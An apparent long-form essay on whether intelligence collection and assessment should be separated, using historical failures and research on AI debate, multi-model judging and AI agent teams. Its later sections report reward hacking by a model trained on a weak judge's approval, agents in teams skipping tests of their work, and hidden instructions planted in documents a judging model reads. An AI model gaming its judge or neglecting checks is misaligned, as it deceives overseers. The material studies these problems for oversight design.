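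More generally, if each search succeeds with probability *x*, the second one raises a lone investigator's chance of a bonus by

*x*(1 − 2*x*)

At *x* = 0.5 this falls to zero, so no bonus of this kind would persuade an investigator who finds evidence half the time to search the second side.

A lone investigator who has found evidence on both sides also has a reason to hide the evidence for one side, since showing everything leaves the policy unchanged and earns the investigator nothing. In the example, this situation arises 16 percent of the time. Opposed advocates also want to hide evidence that hurts their case, but each gains by revealing what the other would hide.

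The advantage disappears if the minister can pay for evidence directly. If paid 2.5 units for each verified finding, one investigator would look for evidence on both sides and show all of it. The model also assumes that nobody can fake evidence and that the minister weighs it without a preference of his own.

Team B did not meet these terms, because it argued one side against official estimators who were not advocates for the other. The Senate committee found that the estimators held a wide range of views and that the exercise had wrongly cast them as doves. Wallop's proposal for separate teams, each making the best case the evidence allowed, was much closer to the model. Even with such teams, Soviet intentions would have been a poor subject, because neither side could produce a document that settled the question.

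### What a rival team needs

A rival team must see the raw material, or its judgment depends on the collectors' choices about what to translate and pass on. In 1973, Israeli naval intelligence, a rival to Aman (military intelligence), had its own material. Oren notes that the head of naval intelligence saw unusual movements of Egyptian ships and, with the navy chief's approval, issued a war warning to the fleet while Aman still thought war unlikely.

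A rival team also needs some power to direct collection, because argument alone rarely settles a question when there is little evidence. In the late 1950s, American agencies disagreed widely about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union was deploying, with the Air Force's estimate the highest and the Army's and Navy's much lower. A national estimate of December 1957 allowed for as many as 500 by mid-1961. The dispute lasted until satellites photographed the launch sites in 1961, and the true number was four. The Army and Navy had been closer, but nobody could prove it without the photographs. New satellites and agents take years to prepare, so in practice a rival team would need a guaranteed share of the existing ones.

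A direct channel to the decision-maker keeps the main assessors from burying disagreement the way Aman did in 1973. But a channel achieves little by itself. In 2023, Israel's devil's advocate reached everybody who mattered, but he lacked either the evidence or the reputation to make them act.

Competing analysts should sincerely disagree, and their challenges should not all push the estimate in the same direction. Team B's members believed what they wrote, but nobody of similar standing argued that the Soviet Union was weaker than it looked. Garthoff thinks the United States needed a more imaginative "Team C" in 1976.

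Finally, someone has to record a dissenting unit's objections and whether attacks followed, because readers can't otherwise work out how much a new objection raises the chance of attack. If the unit objects to every reassuring assessment, readers learn nothing from its warnings. Suppose instead that an attack follows 2 percent of reassuring assessments, and that the unit objects before 80 percent of the attacks but also to 20 percent of the assessments that prove correct. Out of 1,000 assessments, it objects to 16 that precede an attack and 196 that don't. An objection then raises the chance of attack from 2 percent to about 7.5 percent, which may well justify switching on a listening device but not mobilising an army.

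A record also helps to end arguments. Pipes was still defending Team B's work ten years after it reported, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted excerpts with the comment that some of the faults Team B identified still harm American assessments. That may be true. But while a forecast of 500 bombers is easy to check, a statement that Soviet leaders "may well expect" superiority is hard to refute even now.

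### Choosing the convenient answer

Rival teams can also give leaders a choice of conclusions. Independence makes a second opinion valuable to an honest leader, but it also helps a dishonest one find support for the conclusion they want. Suppose that each of two teams wrongly reports a threat in 20 percent of harmless cases, and that their errors are independent. A leader who wants to find a threat can then get at least one supporting report in 36 percent of harmless cases (1 − 0.8²). With three teams, the figure is 49 percent.

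Senator Gary Hart believed that this had happened in 1976. He called the use of selected outsiders little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. The timing gave him some grounds, since Ford was facing a strong challenge from the right of his party that year, and a Los Angeles Times article (1993) describes the experiment as a concession to it. Pipes rejected the charge as slander and complained that the committee had let a retired CIA officer draft its report on the CIA's critics.

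Competition can also lead assessors to hedge. According to Oren, when Syria seemed ready to attack again after the 1973 war, Aman's new director gave Dayan 18 possibilities to choose from. This avoided false confidence but left the minister to make the judgment himself.

Leaders with a single assessor can also avoid unwelcome judgments, either by ignoring the assessor or by letting it know what they want to hear. The Senate committee wanted to keep the outside panels but draw their members from the whole range of expert opinion and supervise them more closely. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan doubted that this would end the quarrel, because people who disliked a panel's findings would always call its members biased. A team would be harder to dismiss or favour if everybody could see how its earlier forecasts had turned out.

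## What does separating the roles cost?

Separate teams cost money and take time, and a vital fact can end up with someone who has no power to act on it. On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A preliminary American military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that between 2013 and 2016 the school gained its own fence, public entrances and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) kept listing it as part of the base.

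### A note in the wrong tool

According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

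Users had a second chance to catch the error, because the software for developing targets showed alerts to re-verify old entries. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN's sources, reports that senior officials ignored these alerts for the sake of "expediency". Officers at Central Command then reportedly drew up coordinates without checking the DIA's label against recent images.

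This is a strong case against separation. Someone had collected the right fact and understood it, and a single system with access to the note, the photographs and the target list might have shown it to a commander. Commanders who were already bypassing alerts might have bypassed this one too, though a warning that the target was a school would probably have been harder to ignore than an alert that its entry was old.

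Writing to the defense secretary in July, Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures exist for analysts to report doubts about a target and for anyone to review the target afterwards. Without such procedures, linking the databases would not have been enough, because someone also has to be responsible for acting on the doubts.

### Did people or AI make the mistake?

The first detailed account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026), cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that the military had built up over decades, while AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for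 Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compared the strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan.

In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that also cited staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's targeting platform, had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

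The two accounts differ on how much AI contributed, but they agree about the old data. If Maven took in the DIA's label, the human mistake came first, and the software passed it on and made it seem more reliable than it was. Just Security also raises this possibility. Bloomberg's September account probably deserves more weight because it describes an official review, while Albergotti's sources spoke within three weeks of the strike. However, outsiders can't check that review. The Intercept (2026) separately supports the point about staffing, reporting that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

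If the September account is right, Minab is also an argument for separate checking, because the military had lost some of the people who might have done that checking.

The Pentagon still appears not to have published its findings. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to withhold them until after the November elections. A United Nations fact-finding mission published a report in September. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The outdated label could still explain the strike, because officers who thought the building was part of the base would also have aimed at it.

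Counts of the dead differ. Iranian officials put the number above 175, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), and state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. But in April the local prosecutor had lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children.

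### The CIA and the FBI before September 2001

A well-known American example of stovepiping came before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2000 the CIA tracked two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that Mihdhar had an American visa. An FBI officer working in the CIA's bin Laden unit drafted a message to warn the FBI, but a CIA officer held it back. In March the CIA learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

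When the FBI did start looking for Mihdhar, an analyst at its headquarters kept experienced criminal investigators out of the search. The analyst believed that "the wall", the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases, barred them. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the analyst had misread the rules. The FBI also failed to connect its own information. In July an agent in Phoenix warned that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but the agents who arrested a suspicious flight student in Minnesota the next month had not seen the warning.

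The barriers in these failures, which are often cited as proof that separation is dangerous, lay between organisations or offices rather than between collection and assessment. The CIA and the FBI each collected and assessed intelligence. Each organisation, or one office within it, held evidence that another needed. The message about the visa stopped inside a CIA unit where operations officers and analysts worked side by side.

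After 2001 the government removed much of the wall and created the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts could search information from many agencies. The results were mixed. On Christmas Day 2009 a Nigerian man, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him five weeks earlier. A White House review found that analysts at both the CIA and the new centre had access to the important reports but had not put them together. The government had given the two overlapping duties so that one could catch what the other missed.

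Sharing also made secrets easier to steal. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables from a military network. In response, the department cut off the network's access to its cable database, which restored one of the barriers reformers had wanted to remove.

### Analysts who never meet a source

People who work in intelligence have a more direct objection to dividing collection from analysis. Analysts can't judge a report properly unless they know how collectors obtained it, and they can't ask for anything useful unless they know what collectors can obtain. The Iraq case supports both complaints. The weapons analysts who vouched for Curveball had never met him, and the analysts counting tanker trucks did not know that the satellites had started taking more pictures.

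The CIA has acted on this objection twice. In 1986 it put operations officers and analysts together in a Counterterrorist Center, and in 2015 its director, John Brennan, extended the arrangement to most of the agency through ten "mission centers". An analyst in such a centre can walk across the room and ask an operations officer whether an informant could have known what he claims.

Critics of mixing the roles worry that daily operations will absorb the analysts. The record of the Counterterrorist Center gives this some support. Its staff produced a great deal on particular plots and people before 2001, but the 9/11 Commission found that the intelligence community had issued no new national estimate on terrorism after 1997 and had never assembled a full picture of bin Laden's strategy. The centre was also short of people, so mixing the roles may not have been the reason.

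Much of the benefit comes from contact between analysts and collectors, which does not require a shared boss. An analyst could know an informant's background and sit with the officers who run him, and still answer to someone with no stake in the informant's reputation. But analysts who spend every day with collectors may come to share their opinion of a source.

### Betts on cures that cause new failures

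Richard Betts, a political scientist who had worked for a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, made the classic argument against expecting much from reorganisation. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he observed that in the best-known failures, the leaders who read the analysts' work made the crucial mistake most often, analysts sometimes did, and collectors seldom did. The evidence before a surprise is usually ambiguous, and leaders must interpret it under pressure when they already hold firm views.

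Betts then went through the usual remedies and found that each invited a different failure:

- Assuming the worst prevents some surprises, but it leads to expensive false alarms, after which leaders take warnings less seriously.
- Hearing several rival assessments exposes hidden assumptions, but it can leave a leader more confused, or free to pick the view he already held.
- Merging the assessors gives the leader a clear answer by removing some of the disagreement he needed to hear.
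- A permanent devil's advocate guards against complacency until colleagues learn to treat the objections as routine.

He also thought that reforms lose their effect over time. A procedure introduced after a disaster takes time that busy people need for other things, and they comply less as memory of the disaster fades.

Israel's experience fits this argument well. The Agranat Commission blamed a single assessor in 1974, and later governments allowed several assessors, all of whom misjudged Hamas in 2023. But Betts's argument does not show that the new failures are always as bad as the old ones. Some remedies reduce missed attacks only by causing more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both, and so can averaging separate judgments. In the test with invented tribes, averaging made analysts' probabilities much more accurate. Betts accepted that reforms could bring modest improvements,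 but he wanted leaders to plan for the failures that would remain, which Israel's army had not done in 1973.

### Sagan on safeguards that backfire

After the 2001 attacks, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, who studies accidents and near-accidents with nuclear weapons, described three ways extra safeguards can make a system less safe.

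One drawback is that a new safeguard can introduce a new fault or share an old one. An extra guard, for example, might be working for a thief. If each guard has a one in a thousand chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of *n* guards is disloyal is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1 percent with ten guards and 9.5 percent with a hundred. The same calculation applies when an agency shows a secret to more reviewers.

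Just Security compares Minab with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, an example of a shared fault. American aircraft hit the embassy and killed three people after the CIA misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. Military staff had checked the target against several databases, but these still listed the embassy at its old address.

Shirking is another danger, because people take less care when they believe somebody else will catch a mistake. Suppose again that one checker misses one dangerous shipment in ten. Adding a second, independent checker cuts the misses to one in a hundred if both are as careful as the first was alone. But if both relax and each misses more than about 32 percent of dangerous shipments, the pair does worse than the original checker, because 0.32 × 0.32 is just over 0.1. If 30 percent of their misses have a common cause, that threshold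 falls to 24 percent.

So both checkers would have to become at least twice as careless before the second one did any harm. Some checkers do stop checking altogether. At Minab, the DIA, the targeting officers, the military lawyers and the commander all had some duty to confirm that the building was a lawful target. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old label would not have exposed the error. Published accounts don't establish whether each group was relying on the others or had too little time.

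Finally, safeguards can make leaders overconfident and lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Dayan felt safe in 1973 partly because he believed the listening devices were on. Similarly, a target that has passed review year after year may look safe, even if every reviewer read the same entry.

Sagan's argument counts most against plans that only add reviewers. It applies less directly to separating collection from assessment, because a collector and an assessor do different jobs and neither is a backup for the other. Sagan also did not claim that redundancy always fails. Designers have to ask what a new safeguard has in common with the existing ones and how people will behave once it is in place.

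### When there is little time

Delay can be decisive when an attack is close. In 1973 Marwan's warning reached Israel's defence minister and chief of staff at about four in the morning, and the war began at about two that afternoon. A second team that needed a day to study the message would have been useless. In general, a check is worth waiting for if

(reduction in the chance of a mistake) × (harm from the mistake) > (chance that the threat arrives during the wait) × (harm from being late)

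In the cargo case, the ship docks in six days, so taking a day to check does almost no harm. A missile may arrive within half an hour, so a check that long would finish too late.

Even then, an independent check is possible if somebody has prepared it. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers looked at the raw data from the warning satellites and radars, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. They could check quickly because the sensors were already running and they didn't need permission to see the data.

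Systems that join collection and judgment are attractive because they save time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven replaced "eight or nine systems" with a single tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may have been unable to keep up.

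But speed is a poor excuse for what happened at Minab. The school was a fixed building that had been on a list for years, and the attackers chose the day the war began. If rechecking a target takes twenty minutes, 42 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. Leaving a doubtful building off the first day's list would also have set the campaign back very little. The argument from speed is much stronger for a mobile missile launcher that may move within the hour.

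The need for extra staff is harder to dismiss, because specialists are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. Splitting a small group of experts into two teams can leave neither with enough knowledge, as happened to Israel's tiny devil's advocate office. A service with only three people who understand a subject may do better to have them write down their judgments separately before they talk, which takes an hour or two and needs no new organisation.

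### Dividing judgment without hiding evidence

Much of the case against separation is really an objection to withholding evidence from people who need it to make a judgment. A government can let more than one person or body decide what the evidence shows, without needing the others' approval, and still give all of them the evidence they need. It can also withhold evidence without dividing judgment in this way. In 1973 the Mossad's reports reached Aman, but only Aman judged them. In 2002 secrecy kept MI6's new report on Iraqi chemical weapons from the British specialists who could have given a second judgment.

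Separating roles often separates information too, because each new organisation acquires its own computers, secrecy rules and habits. The analyst's note on the school was lost between two such organisations. Linking the tool to the target database would have passed the note on, while leaving the DIA and Central Command under separate leadership and free to disagree.

Sharing everything at once would weaken the division, though, because a second team that reads the first team's conclusion before forming its own may just agree. It is better for both teams to receive the raw reports and whatever the collectors know about the sources, and to exchange conclusions only after each has written one. The teams will still make some of the same errors because they have the same evidence. Some sources are also too vulnerable for many people to know about. A service can let a few outside assessors see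 such a source's file, but that makes a leak a little more likely.

The inquiry into the Minab strike also confused the two. The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command so that the command would not judge itself, but Central Command has held the report since April. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* quoted sources who said the command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews and let only a handful of officers see it, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

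The DIA had not received the usual request for a full review of the intelligence either. An American official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review and had to be separate from any agency with a role in the strike. That is a good reason not to let the DIA judge its own label, but it doesn't justify withholding the findings from the analysts who maintain the target database.

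## How could the roles be separated inside an AI system?

An agency can divide judgment in software, as it can among people, by having several programs and analysts judge the same evidence, with none controlling what the others see. It could divide judgment this way at several points between the first search and the decision to act. Nobody seems to have tested such designs on real threats. The evidence comes from laboratory tasks, intelligence history and, for one design, half a century of missile warning.

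### Let the judge read the evidence

In an ordinary pipeline, the agent that searches also summarises what it found, and the judge (the model or person who writes the assessment) works from that summary. Instead, the agent could log every search, ranked list and document, and the judge could read the log.

Software can make it very hard to alter such a log unnoticed. It computes a hash for each entry, a short string of characters that changes completely if a single letter of the entry changes. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before. Anyone who rewrites an old entry therefore has to recompute every later hash, and an inspector who kept a copy of the latest hash will see that it no longer matches.

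In the cargo case, the log would preserve the link between the informant and the freight agent. The judge could also use it to tell whether a search had found nothing or had never been run, which Dayan could not do in 1973.

The search experiment by Xiao and Yu gives this design some support, since the order of documents swayed agents that had to search but hardly affected models that received all the evidence. How much the evidence helps depends on the model judging it. In trials where a misleading document came first and the agent could make only three tool calls, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer 43 percent of the time when it never opened the document supporting the right one, but in none of the 58 trials in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66 percent of the trials in which it opened that document.

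The main drawback of a log is the time it takes to read. If the agent's searches return 250 passages of 300 words each, the log holds 75,000 words. A model can process that quickly, but a person would need about five hours. A log also puts many secrets in one place and exposes the judge to text that opponents wrote, which may include hidden instructions for a language model. The judging model should therefore have no tools that such instructions could lead it to misuse.

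A log can't make up for bad collection, and hashes protect a forged document as well as a genuine one.

### Have someone else grade the sources

NATO forces commonly grade a report with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. In an AI pipeline, a separate program or officer could assign these grades before the judge reads the log. The grader would need the source's file, including past reports, access and motives, but should not see the draft assessment. The collector could add a comment but not change the grade.

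The grader's most valuable note may be that two reports have the same origin. Suppose the minister's assessor starts with a 10 percent chance that the drums are for a weapon, and judges a report like the informant's to be three times as likely if they are as if they are not. Two independent reports of that kind raise the chance to 50 percent. If both come from the freight agent, they count as one report and raise it to only 25 percent.

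This design addresses the Curveball failure, in which the DIA left analysts who had never met Curveball to judge whether he was truthful. The historical case for the design is good, but there is little direct evidence from AI systems. AI judges tend to approve answers from models that make the same mistakes they do, so a grader that has to assess AI-written summaries should probably come from a different developer than the model that wrote them.

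Outside grading requires the service to show an informant's file to more people or more software. Most websites have no useful record, so an honest grader will often have to say that it can't judge them. A bad grade also misleads every judge who relies on it, which creates a new common cause of failure. Judges should therefore see the reasons for a grade and be free to disagree with it.

### Send a second collector after the other explanation

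One agent could search for evidence that the drums are for a weapon while another searches for evidence that they are for dye. Both would have the same access and the same number of searches, and neither would see the other's results before finishing.

Starting each agent from a different explanation is meant to stop an early theory from steering all the collection. Xiao and Yu found that a wrong suggestion from the user badly damaged some agents' searches, but that a correct suggestion generally improved accuracy. If one of the explanations is right, the agent that starts from it should therefore benefit.

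*Failing to Falsify* tested a related idea with a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and has to discover the rule they follow by proposing other sets of three and hearing whether they fit. Suppose the rule is "rising numbers" but the player suspects "even numbers rising by two". Trying 8, 10 and 12 teaches the player little, because that set fits both rules. The player would discover the mistake by trying 1, 2 and 3, which fits only the real rule.

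The researchers instructed models either to construct a set that was the opposite of the last one in some respect, or to keep track of two rules at once, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't. In six models that reason at length before answering, these instructions raised the success rate from 42 to 56 percent on average. The two-rule instruction, which is closer to having a rival collector, lowered success in three of the five models that answered without reasoning first. Most of the models are old, but the result suggests that a weak model may not be able to handle two explanations at once, which is a reason to give each explanation to a separate agent.

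Adding an instruction costs much less than running a second agent, and sometimes it is enough. When Xiao and Yu instructed Qwen3-Next to look for evidence against its leading theory, it recovered 23 of the 34 percentage points of accuracy it had lost after a wrong suggestion. MiniMax did worse with the same instruction, so an agency would have to test the instruction on its own model.

A second collector roughly doubles the amount of searching, and somebody has to choose the rival explanation. If the drums hold a pesticide, both agents are looking for the wrong thing. The second collector will also nearly always find something, since 40,000 documents about shipping are bound to include a few about dye. A judge who sees the same number of documents from each agent may think the question is evenly balanced. The log should therefore show how many searches each agent ran and how many came back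 empty.

### Should the two sides argue?

The two collectors could also argue their cases before the judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a judge who could not find a flaw alone would recognise it once the opposing system pointed it out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it over three rounds with strict word limits. The judge could not read the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

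| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, because persuasive skill gave a bigger advantage to the side with the right answer, but more persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) highlights an earlier experiment in which many human judges reached the wrong answer because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

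Much of what debaters contributed in these tests was passages from a story the judge could not see. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5 percent, well above the result for debate. Debate may therefore be less useful when the judge has the evidence, and later experiments mostly support this.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using human judges who already held differing beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues then ran a larger test of prior beliefs, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 people and ten little-known scientific subjects. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is not far above the 50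 percent expected from guessing. A single adviser made no significant difference.

AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, although that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. A weighted vote by several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

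In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model that could see the problem judged whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique. One written critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added almost nothing.

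Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but an agency could test both conditions on old cases before running a debate. Adversarial debate may not be the best format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 experimental conditions when advisers worked to resolve their disagreement than when they debated.

Debate can also be part of a model's training. A model trained on a weaker judge's approval tends to find wrong answers that the judge approves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added a critic while training a Gemini model on mathematics. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic. In early trials, however, the critic won nearly every time because the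 judge favored its very long critiques, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

For a threat report, this suggests using one short critique from a model that has proved able to find the judge's mistakes. The critique is more likely to help a human judge than an AI judge, provided the human has time to check it against the log.

### Get a second judgment without showing the first

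A second judge could guard against deference by starting from the raw evidence and committing to an answer before seeing anyone else's, whereas a critic responds to an existing answer. In panels run by Carro and colleagues, identical AI judges gave their first answers and then discussed the question. Judges that were right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer more often than judges that were wrong adopted it. In panels of different models, the reverse happened.

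Choosing a different model matters because errors overlap. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, estimated how far this limits even an unlimited number of judges. They assume that each judge has the same accuracy α, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ in how difficult they find each question. With the best possible way of combining the answers, the error rate can't fall below

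Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. On medical questions, the estimated correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same developer and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different ones. For models that are right 80 percent of the time, the limit is 17 percent at a correlation of 0.8 and 9 percent at 0.4. More copies of similar models can't get an agency below 17 percent, however many it runs.

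The measured improvement was much smaller than this suggests. Choosing five models for both accuracy and how much their errors differed gave an error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate models. Choosing mainly for difference did no better than choosing for accuracy alone, because it brought in weak models. Turkmen and colleagues also needed thousands of questions with known answers to choose the models. An agency without that many solved cases can only choose roughly, for example by taking the best available model from another developer.

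A second judge helps most when somebody investigates disagreements, and achieves little if nobody has time to do so. Suppose that two judges each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10 percent of cases, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Out of 100 cases, they disagree on 9 and are both wrong on 5.5, on average. If a person investigates those nine disagreements and resolves them all correctly, the error rate falls from 10 to 5.5 percent.

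### Confirm with a different kind of sensor

Since the early 1970s, the United States has had two ways to detect a missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles several minutes later. Officers look for confirmation from both before reporting an attack with high confidence. They call this rule "dual phenomenology" because the two systems detect different physical effects. Sunlight on clouds can set off a false warning from an infrared sensor, but not from a radar. In 1960, a radar in Greenland produced a false missile warning when it picked up the rising moon, which an infrared satellite would not have done.

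Three false alarms show the uses and limits of such a rule. In November 1979, when training data looked like an attack, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one.

On 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber command showed missiles coming from submarines. The number of missiles changed without any pattern, and other command posts had different figures. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers telephoned the air defence command, where the sensors showed no missiles. Engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. The system constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip had replaced some of those zeros with twos.

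The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the report was real. Radars could not yet have detected the missiles. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. The radars later detected nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches.

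In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working, and the fault was in the computers between them and the screens. Officers saved the situation by bypassing those computers and checking the original data. In 1983 the second sensor was too slow to help with the first decision, so Petrov relied on an assumption about how Americans would attack. It happened to be right, unlike the assumption about Egypt that Aman had relied on.

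Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand and their faults are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days. But the rule leaves more real attacks unconfirmed. If each sensor misses 5 percent of attacks, only about 90 percent will show up on both. Waiting for the radar also uses up part of a missile's roughly half-hour flight.

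AI could weaken this protection without anyone changing the rule. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in the wider network of sensors and intelligence systems may give leaders false confidence in what they see. If one model combined the satellite and radar data and reported only "confirmed", a single fault could affect both channels, as happened with the shared computers in 1979. Data from each sensor therefore needs to reach decision-makers separately.

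The design suits threats that can be physically detected. An inspector at the port could take a chemical sample from the drums, which would be much better evidence than another report from someone who knows the freight agent. But no sensor can detect what the buyer intends to do with the chemical.

### Mark every claim

American rules require intelligence agencies to tell recipients when AI has substantially influenced data. A label on each claim would be more useful. It could identify the passage behind the claim and show whether the model quoted it, paraphrased it, inferred it or supplied it from its training. For an inference, the label would also list the claims it rests on.

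A program can check some of this. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a tool compared each of the debaters' quotations with the story and marked it verified only if the words matched exactly. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. The same check would catch an invented quotation from a shipping manifest. It would not catch a real quotation taken out of context, such as the informant's statement that the drums hold an ingredient of a blister agent, quoted without the part about dye works.

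Marks would have been especially useful in the financial pipeline that calculated a percentage from a false cost figure, because a reader could have traced the percentage back to the original filing in one step.

Forty marks on a page are tiresome to read, though, and officers who bypass alerts about old targets may well ignore them. Some marks will point to documents the reader isn't cleared to open, so the reader will have to rely on the source's grade. Marks also disappear when somebody retypes a paragraph or asks another chatbot to tidy it up, so the system that distributes reports would have to reject unmarked text.

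### Put somebody in charge of the whole

When a system has a collector, a grader, a rival, two judges and a citation checker, each can assume that another will catch a mistake. Sagan described this problem among human guards, and teams of AI agents have an equivalent.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task they had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions gave them two goals they could not both meet: catching at least 95 percent of cases and keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient.

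With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap.

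Transcripts of the sepsis runs help explain the difference. Agents in teams kept to their own modules. They were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Review did not reliably help, whether each coder had a reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or everything went to the manager. The researchers also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety was no more reliable. With responsibility shared, each agent may have had the same reason as before to finish its own part and stop.

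The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead made the team test and repair more. The document did not have this effect, but it seems to have made agents more cautious in their own work.

All the models came from one developer, and the experiment measured how the agents chose between safety and cost, not whether they got the facts right. A program that treats every patient would get a perfect safety score. Similarly, a safety lead in threat assessment might reduce missed threats only by raising more alarms, so the agency would have to count both missed threats and false alarms.

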